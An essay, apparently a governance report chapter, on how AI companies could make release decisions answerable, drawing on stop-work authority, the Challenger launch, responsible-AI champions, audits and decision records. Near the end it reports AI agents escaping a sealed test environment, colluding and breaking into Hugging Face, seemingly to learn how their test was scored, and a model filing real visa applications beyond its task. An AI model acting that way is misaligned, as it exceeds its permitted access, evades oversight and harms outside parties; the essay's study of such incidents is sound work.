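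Google has long had a milder version of the problem, with tools that make the same edit across thousands of files. It reviews the process that generates the changes, then asks teams to object only to problems specific to their own code. A team can take a wider concern to an oversight group, but it cannot veto the process. This makes sense for a tool that behaves predictably, but a language model's competence is uneven, as *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes, and reviewers cannot learn its weak spots as they would a colleague's. An AI company that wants review to remain an effective check would probably have to decide which code a human must always read, starting with its safety tests and safeguards.

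### Stop-work authority

In many hazardous industries, any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe, whatever their rank. Unlike code review, which happens at a fixed point, this stop-work authority can be used whenever a danger appears. A 2013 US rule for offshore oil and gas lets anyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, if it creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The people doing the job must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

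Many workers can stop a job, but only on narrow grounds and only temporarily. They don't have to convince anyone first, because work stays paused while a more senior person considers the objection.

Workers may still hesitate to use the right to stop work. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The workers there had that authority, and federal investigators listed the failure to use it after repeated warnings as one of the contributing causes. Someone has to recognise that the warnings together indicate an emergency, and then halt an expensive job in front of colleagues who want to finish it.

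### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal properly. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past the seals. The forecast for the morning was far colder, so the engineers advised NASA to wait until it was at least 53°F.

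According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA managers then challenged the recommendation in a conference call, pointing out that gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. A senior executive then told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

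Thiokol had something close to a veto, since one of the NASA managers had said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. But the veto belonged to the company, and its engineers could only advise their managers, who could give it up.

Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. They could not prove it from their data, partly because no shuttle had flown in such cold. An engineer who doubts that a new AI model is safe is often in a similar position, because the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has tested yet.

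NASA asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah did. The document presented the conclusion as an engineering assessment and did not mention that the engineers still objected. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute. NASA had already bypassed another safeguard repeatedly. It the put a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived it six times in a row. The commission found that Challenger flew without any record of a waiver.

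The Challenger case shows that the people deciding whether to launch needed to know about the engineers' objection, whatever they then chose to do. It cannot show how often managers should defer to engineers. People remember it because the engineers were right, and nobody has a comparable record of all the launches that engineers opposed and that went safely.

### How NASA handles dissent now

NASA adopted its current procedure after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. An employee who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or ask for a formal review. For a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next manager up, and the manager above that one also learns of the dispute. If there is no time for this, the two sides present the case orally and document it afterwards. The manager's decision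 goes to the dissenter in writing and into the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

A dissent does not automatically halt work at NASA, but engineering and safety specialists outside the project's management and budget have a separate power to block it. A project needs their agreement to get an exception from certain technical requirements.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, who then led the agency, overruled them, but unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew what the objections were. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned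 safely, though that doesn't settle who was right about the risk.

### What a model launch could borrow

AI companies could adopt owner approval fairly easily. A company could name an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or harm to children, and require that person's approval before release. The owner could block a release only on agreed grounds, for example if the team had skipped a required test or tested an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of the same work, but it can only make recommendations.

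An unlimited right for any employee to stop a launch would work less well. Suppose 500 people each have a 1% chance of objecting strongly enough to use it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%, so almost every launch would stop. On an oil rig, the requirement that danger be imminent limits the number of stops, but the harm from a model may be months away and hard to predict. It would be more practical to let an employee with specific evidence hold a release for a day or two, and to require a written answer from someone outside the launch team before it went ahead. For dangers during training, an immediate stop makes more sense, and OpenAI's rule on serious alarms already comes close to one.

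NASA requires a dispute to reach the manager above the one deciding it, a rule that would matter most near the top of an AI company. If the chief executive approves releases, the next level up is the board. Directors would need to see the objection in the engineer's own words before the release, since a summary from the executives could leave out the disagreement, as Thiokol's document did. Engineers would not need a veto for this to work. The chief executive could still release the model, but would have to sign a statement answering the objection.

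The company would also have to protect the time reviewers need. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much humans review, and how closely, alongside targets for output. A release review could record how long each approver had with the evidence and whether they asked any questions. Others could then see if someone had approved a 200-page report ten minutes after it arrived.

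## Ethics, security and safety advocates within product teams

A champion belongs to the product team and can object while colleagues are still deciding what to build, whereas reviewers usually see work after it is done.

Suppose an engineer is the champion on a team designing a tool that ranks job applicants. She spends most of her week writing the ranking code. When a colleague proposes training the tool on ten years of past hiring decisions, she can warn that it may copy the recruiters' prejudices and ask a central office to help her design a test for that.

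A guild member might know as much about biased data as the team's champion does, but guild members choose what to work on, and perhaps none will choose this tool. A full-time safety researcher has more time and probably more expertise, but usually works outside the team and may not hear about the tool until someone requests a review. The champion has a duty to this team, but she also shares its deadline, and the manager who wants the launch probably writes her performance review.

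### How champion programmes work

Companies had security champions well before they had AI champions. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) describes the problem these roles are meant to solve, which is that developers may not want responsibility for security and nobody may be sure who has it. A company with enough security specialists can move them into its product teams. Otherwise it can assign the role to a developer already on the team, who pays special attention to security and helps the team and the specialists share what they know.

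Microsoft has published more than most companies about how it runs this role. It has had champions for security, open-source software and other subjects for years, and it based the structure of its AI programme partly on its security and privacy work. In the World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020), an author from Microsoft says that champions have other full-time jobs and take on the role because they know or care about the subject. Enthusiasm matters more than seniority. A technical team's champion might be a data scientist who also knows some social science, while a sales team's champion would advise on risky customer requests.

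Champions teach their colleagues the basic concepts, such as how to judge the likelihood and severity of a harm. They help the team follow the company's rules, advise its leaders, and escalate difficult cases to the central office. The central office trains the champions. In 2024, Microsoft trained champions and others in its responsible-AI community on new policies, tools for measuring risks, and topics where AI and security overlap, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

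The time champions need for the role is easy to overlook. Microsoft's internal IT organisation, for example, had more than 80 AI projects under way in 2026. If ten champions shared them equally and each project took six hours (both figures are hypothetical), each champion would need at least 48 hours, more than a working week. A champion whose manager sets aside no time for this will have to neglect the main job or read the documents quickly.

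### Whether security champions reduce defects

Good evidence that champions lead to more secure software is hard to find. The definition of a champion in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* comes from industry webinars, in which speakers recommend practices to one another. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study of the German software industry, ends with a call for research on whether security measures such as awareness programmes and changes to the development process are effective. A champion programme has elements of both, so companies that adopt one do so largely because it seems likely to work.

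A survey could find that developers with a champion feel more confident about security, but that would measure only their attitude. Counting security flaws is better, though counting only those found before release can mislead. Suppose a team used to find 20 flaws before each release and miss 10, and with a champion it finds 26 and misses 4. It now reports 30% more flaws before release, which may look like worse code, but 60% fewer reach users.

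A convincing study would therefore track flaws found after release and how long teams took to fix them. It would also need a fair comparison, because the first teams to get a champion often already care about security. A company could do this fairly cheaply by introducing champions in stages and choosing at random which teams get them first.

### Microsoft's responsible-AI champions

Microsoft launched its Responsible AI Champions programme in 2020. Microsoft (2021) described the champions as some of the spokes in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Leadership appointed them to engineering and sales teams to spot problems and help colleagues assess them. The hub consisted of a committee of scientific and engineering experts, an engineering group that built tools, and the Office of Responsible AI, which set policy.

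The programme still existed in 2026, with more layers of management above it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published that September, champions across the company's product groups support day-to-day use of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for AI projects. Above them are division-level leaders, then corporate vice-presidents who sit on a Responsible AI Council. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council.

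Champions have also acquired a formal part in reviews, at least in the IT organisation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article from March 2026, explains how a project there gets approval:

1. During the design phase, the engineering team registers the new system in an online portal and names the champion who should review it.

2. The team's answers determine what else it must do. Plans to publish the tool outside the company, for instance, trigger different requirements.

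3. Before release, the team documents the data it will use, the harms it foresees and what it has done about them.

4. If the system involves generative AI or a sensitive use, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams join the assessment.

5. The system can go live once it has cleared all the requirements and reviews.

Formally, this is a blocking review, but Microsoft does not explain who can overrule a champion or what happens if the champion and the engineering manager disagree. The article's examples are also fairly low-stakes. One assistant lets employees report a burnt-out light, and another answers questions about the lunch menu. A champion who delayed either by a week would do the company very little harm.

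For riskier projects, a champion's main power is probably to bring in the central office. Microsoft requires a referral to that office when an AI system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury or restrict human rights. The office handled just over 200 of these cases between July 2019 and January 2021, or about 11 a month. In the year to June 2026 it handled more than 450, or about 38 a month. Staff in the responsible-AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the latest cases. This suggests that people close to the work do escalate problems, although Microsoft does not say how many of them were champions.

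At least one referral led Microsoft to turn down business. A police department in California wanted real-time facial recognition for its officers' body and dashboard cameras, and the company declined because it judged the use premature. This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't identify who first objected. Microsoft also reports that it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. This suggests the process is heavily used, but the total doesn't show how often a reviewer's objection changed anything.

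### What ethics workers told researchers

Independent evidence on this kind of work comes mainly from interviews, mostly with people whose job was ethics or who led ethics projects. Few were champions in the strict sense. The interviewees usually worked alongside several product teams and tried to influence all of them, so they knew less about each team from the inside than a champion would, but they also depended less on any one team's manager.

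In an early study, *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people they called "ethics owners", meaning people responsible for ethics across several divisions of a company. All worked at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or sizeable office in California, and most were team leaders or senior specialists. The ethics owners struggled to establish how their companies defined ethics and whether lawyers, engineers or somebody else should be responsible for it. The researchers concluded that the companies might absorb ethics into their existing beliefs in the market, merit and technical fixes, so that it no longer challenged those beliefs.

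*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people working on fairness or responsible AI. Their most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that incentives were misaligned, and that their companies acted only under outside pressure. Some companies had begun to use common frameworks and to look for problems in advance, but these practices were not yet widespread.

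*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same pattern in more detail. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees were surprised to find product teams generally friendly. People on those teams said they wanted to help but had to get to launch. Quarterly goals rewarded revenue and user numbers, so engineers who delayed a product over an ethical concern might damage their own careers. Frequent reorganisations, which left one intern with three bosses in three months, also broke up the working relationships that ethics workers depended on.

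The researchers also interviewed a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed the company's fairness team, because fairness issues rarely came up and each team had its own standards. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

These studies agree with one another, but they rely on what people said about their own influence, and none compared the resulting products. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, although those with a grievance may have been more willing.

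Most of this research also predates chatbots becoming the industry's main product, and companies have since created formal reviews that the interviewees asked for but did not have. Microsoft, for example, now requires teams to register projects in a portal during the design phase. The findings most likely to hold in 2026 are about barriers that such a process cannot remove, including launch pressure and the way companies reward their staff.

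### Lack of authority or lack of methods

These advocates have weak influence, perhaps because they lack the authority to make anyone fix the problems they identify. Another plausible explanation is that they lack usable methods, so they cannot show convincingly that a problem exists or tell a team what would count as solving it.

The two explanations imply different outcomes when a team's product fails a clear test. If poor methods were the real obstacle, the team should fix the product, but if the advocate lacked authority, the team might well launch it anyway.

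Several findings suggest that advocates need more authority. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted the power to require changes before a launch, and one former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a product. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms reported that clients or employers had not carried out at least one of their recommendations. Participants at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at different levels of a company a veto. *It's about power* (2023), by Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb, offers a similar explanation in its title and asks what software engineers feel they can do about their ethical concerns.

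Other findings suggest that the problem is a lack of methods. Metcalf and colleagues note that people responsible for security or legal matters could rely on established practices and measures, while ethics owners had none. When Microsoft piloted the first version of its Responsible AI Standard with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, some struggled with its open-ended questions and asked for more concrete requirements, tools and templates. The company itself was running the pilot, so a lack of authority does not easily explain their trouble.

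One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said engineers also asked him what score they needed on a fairness test, such as 80% or 85%, and he often had no good answer. A security champion can usually point to a known flaw and its fix, but reasonable people may disagree about what a fair hiring tool would do.

Vague standards can also strengthen the people who interpret them. Rakova and colleagues discuss earlier research by Bamberger and Mulligan on corporate privacy officers, who gained autonomy and power partly because the outside rules were ambiguous. Their companies had to satisfy those rules and relied on the officers' judgement to do so. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, however, found that unclear law made it harder to persuade anyone that the company needed to act. The difference may be that the privacy officers had a mandate. When a company must follow someone's interpretation,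 vague rules give that person discretion. Otherwise, the company can use the vagueness as an excuse not to act.

Some problems that seem to be about method are also about authority. An intern in the same study was assigned to find evidence that a platform should slow down some of its users' activity to prevent harm. He had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Better data might have helped him, but he also faced the same burden of proof as the Challenger engineers. Somebody had decided that the product team could carry on unless the ethics team proved its case.

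Ethics workers tend to blame managers for not listening, while Microsoft, as the employer, stresses that its first rules were too vague. Each explanation is convenient for the people who give it. Taken together, the evidence suggests that poor methods are the bigger obstacle early in a project, when a willing team doesn't know what to test, and that lack of authority matters more near the launch, when the team understands the problem but has no time to fix it.

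A threshold agreed in advance could help with both. If the team sets a number for how much more often the hiring tool may reject qualified women than qualified men, the champion can point to a failed test instead of arguing with her manager. Someone senior still has to make the number binding. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been told that it would change everything if the chief executive made a measure of ethics or fairness one of the company's main goals.

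### The case for champions

The main argument for champions is that they are present early. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a missed deadline. An interviewee who worked on ethics reviews thought early contact would remove most of the anger the reviews caused.

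The champion needs far less authority to succeed with the same objection and evidence if she raises them early. Suppose that replacing the hiring tool's training data would take three weeks. In the first month of a six-month project, she would be proposing a change of plan, but two weeks before launch she would be proposing a delay, which her manager may have to explain to customers who already have a date.

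Champions also know the product. Some teams in the study tried to hand all the ethical work to the outside specialist, even though only the team understood its own model. Outside specialists also spent a lot of effort on diplomacy. One tried to find out in advance who had the most influence in each team, and another worried about sending engineers too many messages. A champion already knows whom to persuade and can raise a concern in an ordinary meeting. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. That claim is easier to believe when it comes from a champion, who is already building the product.

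Ethics workers in the study sometimes gave up on indifferent teams and concentrated on the ones that welcomed them, much as Google's testing volunteers did. If a company appoints a champion to every team, the indifferent teams at least have one, and the company doesn't have to rely on guilds, which typically have low attendance.

For frontier models, a champion on the product team may get involved too late. Product teams often build applications on a model that another team or company has already trained. Their champion can restrict what the application does or argue for a different model, but cannot change the original model's training. A developer of frontier models would need champions among the researchers who choose the training data and decide which tests to run.

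Champions are also badly placed to give the advice their teams least want to hear. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. A champion who said so would be asking her colleagues to drop work on which their promotions might depend. One interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and saw no protection if he did. Others stayed in their jobs but described speaking up as a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

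A company could reduce that pressure by having champions report their findings to a central office, where someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the product would decide whether to hold the release. Microsoft's procedure partly does this by bringing in central experts to assess generative AI. It would work better if champions could call in those experts without first asking their managers' permission.

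## Written records that make decisions answerable

If nobody writes down a champion's objection, the vice-president who approves the launch may never hear of it, even if everyone in the room took it seriously. A year later, the people who were there may remember it differently. A decision record sets out what someone decided, on what evidence and over which objections, so anyone who later questions the decision can check those memories against it.

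### What a record needs

Most company documents would do little to make a decision answerable. A useful record has to name the person who decided, because "the launch team approved the release" lets a dozen people blame one another. It needs a date from before the decision took effect, since anyone who writes down the reasons afterwards already knows how things turned out. It should include or link to the evidence and identify the model version that staff tested. It should also include each objection in the objector's own words, with a reply. Finally, somebody with the power to act on the record has to read it.

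Thiokol's document on the Challenger launch had a signature, a date and engineering reasons, but not the engineers' objection.

A manager can also soften a document after its author has finished it, as reportedly happened to a risk assessment of Google's chatbot Bard. Software that keeps every version makes this easier to detect.

### Who writes which record, and for whom

AI companies already produce a lot of paperwork. These are the main kinds that bear on a release:

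| Record | Usual writer | When | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design document | The engineer proposing the work | Before building starts | Colleagues who will comment on it |
| Model card | The team that built the model | Around release | People who want to use the model |
| System card | The developer's research and safety staff | At release or later | The public |
| Internal audit file | Auditors and the product team | Throughout development | Company leadership |
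| Safety case | The team responsible for the safeguards | Before a release or another risky step | Whoever must approve that step |
| Incident review | The people who handled the incident, sometimes with outsiders | After something has gone wrong | Staff who could prevent a repeat, sometimes regulators |

A design document is often the most candid of these records, because its author wants colleagues to find the flaws while they are still easy to fix. But it usually settles a technical choice, such as how a filter should work, and the author may never update it.

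A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and offshore oil companies wrote them long before AI developers did. The format helps objectors because they can point to the step in the argument that fails instead of having to prove that the whole system is dangerous.

Model cards and system cards explain a decision to people outside the company, who can rarely change it. They can also arrive late. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. Google had called that first release experimental, but people were already using the model when the report came out.

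### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that compiles its records while the product team is still working. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The idea comes partly from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep a "design history file" as evidence that they followed the required steps.

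The paper follows an invented consultancy with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping. The product team hands over its plan and confirms the principles it claims to follow. The auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who might be affected and how badly. They hardly touch the system itself.

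2. Mapping. The auditors list who worked on the system and what each person contributed. They interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety-engineering exercise that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. The photo booth could shut out autistic customers or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual.

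3. Artifact collection. The auditors check that the expected documents exist, including a model card and a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what is in it. In the photo booth example, the datasheet reveals that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

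5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report. The photo booth could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the customer's permission on screen first. The abuse tool might stall or be dropped altogether.

The team commits to its principles before anyone has seen a test result, since otherwise it could choose the ones the product happened to satisfy. The list of contributors also helps with Bovens's problem of many hands, because an investigator would at least know whom to ask. Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, while outsiders often see only what the finished model produces.

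When a document is missing, the auditors may make the product team write it retrospectively, or may write it themselves. This completes the file, but readers could mistake the new document for a record of what the team thought at the time. Labeling it with the date it was actually written would prevent this.

The audit is also advisory. Leadership may use the findings to drop a product, but Raji and colleagues give the auditors no power to force that decision. They don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit, so an executive could avoid an awkward audit by never ordering one. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine. They also expect engineers to ask how equal a system's performance must be across groups, but they don't offer a number, and ethics workers elsewhere could not answer that question either.

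"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A company that updates a model every few weeks would probably have to reuse most of its previous audit file and audit only what had changed.

### What safety frameworks require

Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. A company's promises about its own records therefore matter to people outside the company.

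In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document "relevant reports" to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The Safeguards Report must also disclose any notable limitations in its information, which gives an engineer with doubts another place to record them.

Under this promise, if the chief executive rejects the group's recommendation, the internal record need only include the group's reasoning, not the chief executive's. OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a risk. But none of these rules requires anyone to record a disagreement within the group. If two members opposed a release that the chair then recommended, an employee who asked for the summary could receive an accurate one that mentioned only the test results and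 the recommendation.

For models with High capability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to keep comprehensive records of changes to its computer systems, and to authorise, test and approve those changes before they take effect. The framework also lists an uneditable log of AI agents' actions as a possible safeguard. It sets no comparable standard for the record of a release decision.

One clause does tie a decision to a public explanation. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. It must then announce the change and share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

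### The missing rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* linked the August 2026 announcement of a new *Preparedness Framework* to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also linked the announcement to a security incident that July.

The new version does not appear to have come out by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 5 November, OpenAI gave another model the same rating under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On 18 November, OpenAI described a process in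 which teams write safety cases and need a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, but it presented this as its practice, not as a new framework.

The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company may answer that it did so in *Path to Astra*, which has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Even so, an engineer who thinks a Critical model breached the rules must first work out which document contained them. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

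OpenAI recorded its first doubts about Astra much more promptly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it disclosed that it had concluded the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, that it could not rule out a Critical capability. Readers therefore know roughly what the company believed before it knew the outcome.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

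Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, calls for a published Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. Reporting at intervals makes it easier to see risks that build up across several models, but harder to find the reasons for a particular launch. The reports also take time to read. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, which would take a director more than six hours to read at two minutes a page.

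Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches one of the capability levels the framework treats as dangerous. General release must wait until the "appropriate" corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. On paper, this review can block a release, but the published rule doesn't name the body, so outsiders can't tell who decides.

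### A worked example

Suppose an invented company plans to release a chatbot on 15 March. In January it agreed that no more than one in 1,000 test conversations should help a stalker locate someone. In early March a tester runs 4,000 conversations, and the chatbot helps the stalker in 12 of them, three times the limit. The head of product delays the launch and signs this record:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
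|---|---|---|
| Decision | Delay from 15 to 29 March and add a filter | What exactly did the company decide? |
| Decider | The head of product, by name | Who has to explain it? |
| Date | 8 March, a week before the planned launch | Did the decider know in time? |
| Version | Model build 41, no filter | Did the company test what it released? |
| Evidence | 12 failures in 4,000, against a limit of 4 set on 10 January | Did anyone move the limit to fit the result? |
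| Objections | Sales: two customers may leave. Tester: two weeks is too short to build a good filter | Who disagreed, and why? |
| Replies | To sales: the limit applies whatever the cost. To the tester: the date moves again if the filter fails | Did the decider deal with the objections? |
| Condition | At most 4 failures in 4,000, in a test run by another team | What would have changed the decision? |
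| Reader | The board's safety committee, on 9 March | Who could have intervened? |

On 27 March the other team reports four failures, and the company launches. In June a newspaper finds a victim. The committee can see from the record that the tester doubted the schedule and that the company met its own condition by the narrowest possible margin. Without the record, the head of product could sincerely remember everyone being happy with the filter.

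The committee might also find that the condition was weak. A model that failed twice as often as the limit allowed would still have about a 10% chance of producing four or fewer failures in 4,000 conversations. If the team could run the test three times and report only the best result, that chance would rise to about 27%. The record should therefore list every run.

### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

In 2023 OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

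The account doesn't establish whether Altman lied, misremembered or misunderstood something the lawyer had said. The company could have avoided most of this uncertainty by requiring a short written note, signed by the lawyer and giving a reason, for any model exempted from the review. Murati would then have either found the note or known that no exemption existed.

Hagey describes an earlier case in which paperwork did help. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. She could check the claim because a record existed and, as a director, she was in a position to ask for it.

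The directors learned of the GPT-4 Turbo episode in a less orderly way. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and himself a director, compiled a document about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, relying heavily on screenshots from Murati. He later testified in a lawsuit that the document was 52 pages long, that he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

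Screenshots are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but Sutskever chose these to make a case, and the document came with no reply from Altman. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The dispute is strong evidence that OpenAI kept poor records of safety approvals in 2023, but only weak evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

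### Records made after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

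These reports were possible because software had recorded what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR's inference was that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored, and other researchers can use the same records to dispute it.

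Logs of this kind are poor evidence of what the staff were thinking. To judge whether someone knowingly accepted the risk, an investigator would need a document written before the test, with the name of whoever approved the set-up and their reasons for thinking it would hold.

In October 2026, three US government agencies recommended something close to this in ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include a structured risk assessment before a run, and that the run should start or resume only when leadership is satisfied. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Recording near misses matters because a company may have many before a serious failure, and people outside the company usually won't notice them.

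OpenAI's own rule is looser. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI investigates the root cause of a safety incident and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

Public versions of incident reports tend to omit details. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. OpenAI's Hugging Face report came out faster than the median, after about six and a half weeks. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and companies may have privately recorded details that are missing from the public reports.

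Governments may soon ask AI companies to disclose more. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that when a model could not load a practice version of a US visa form, it found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

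### Whether people will write candidly

The best argument against keeping written records is that they may be used against the company in court. In US litigation, the other side can usually demand relevant documents. A memo showing that a manager overruled an engineer who predicted a harm would be strong evidence for a victim of that harm. Managers may therefore settle such disagreements by phone, which would leave them out of the company's records.

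Companies do avoid creating written records. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid certain words and let many of their chats delete automatically after a day. He did not punish Google for this. Sutskever's disappearing email suggests that employees who want to hold an executive to account can also be nervous about records.

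Software engineers have a partial answer in the blameless incident review. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described asking engineers for a detailed account of what they did, expected and assumed, with a promise not to punish them for it. He argued that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out details, so nobody learns how the mistake happened and someone else makes it again.

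A review that blames no one eases fear of the boss but hardly eases fear of a lawsuit, because an employer cannot promise that a court will be equally forgiving. It also suits slips better than deliberate choices. It makes sense to ask why two windows looked alike when an engineer types a command into the wrong one. But if an executive reads a warning and launches anyway, a review without blame removes the consequences that Bovens thinks accountability requires.

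A company could keep its decision records separate from its incident reviews. The decision record, written beforehand, would name the responsible executive and list the objections, and the board could act on it. The incident review, written afterwards, would explain why the decision had looked reasonable and would not affect anyone's performance rating. Lawmakers could extend this protection. US aviation regulators, for example, generally do not use pilots' confidential safety reports to punish them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

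There is also a legal argument for keeping records. A company accused of recklessness will want to prove that it considered the danger, which is hard to do if it has deleted the messages. A record probably helps a company more than it hurts if the company usually takes objections seriously. If it doesn't, the lawyers' advice to write less serves the company's interests, which is a reason for outsiders to insist on records.

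### Whether documentation changes conduct

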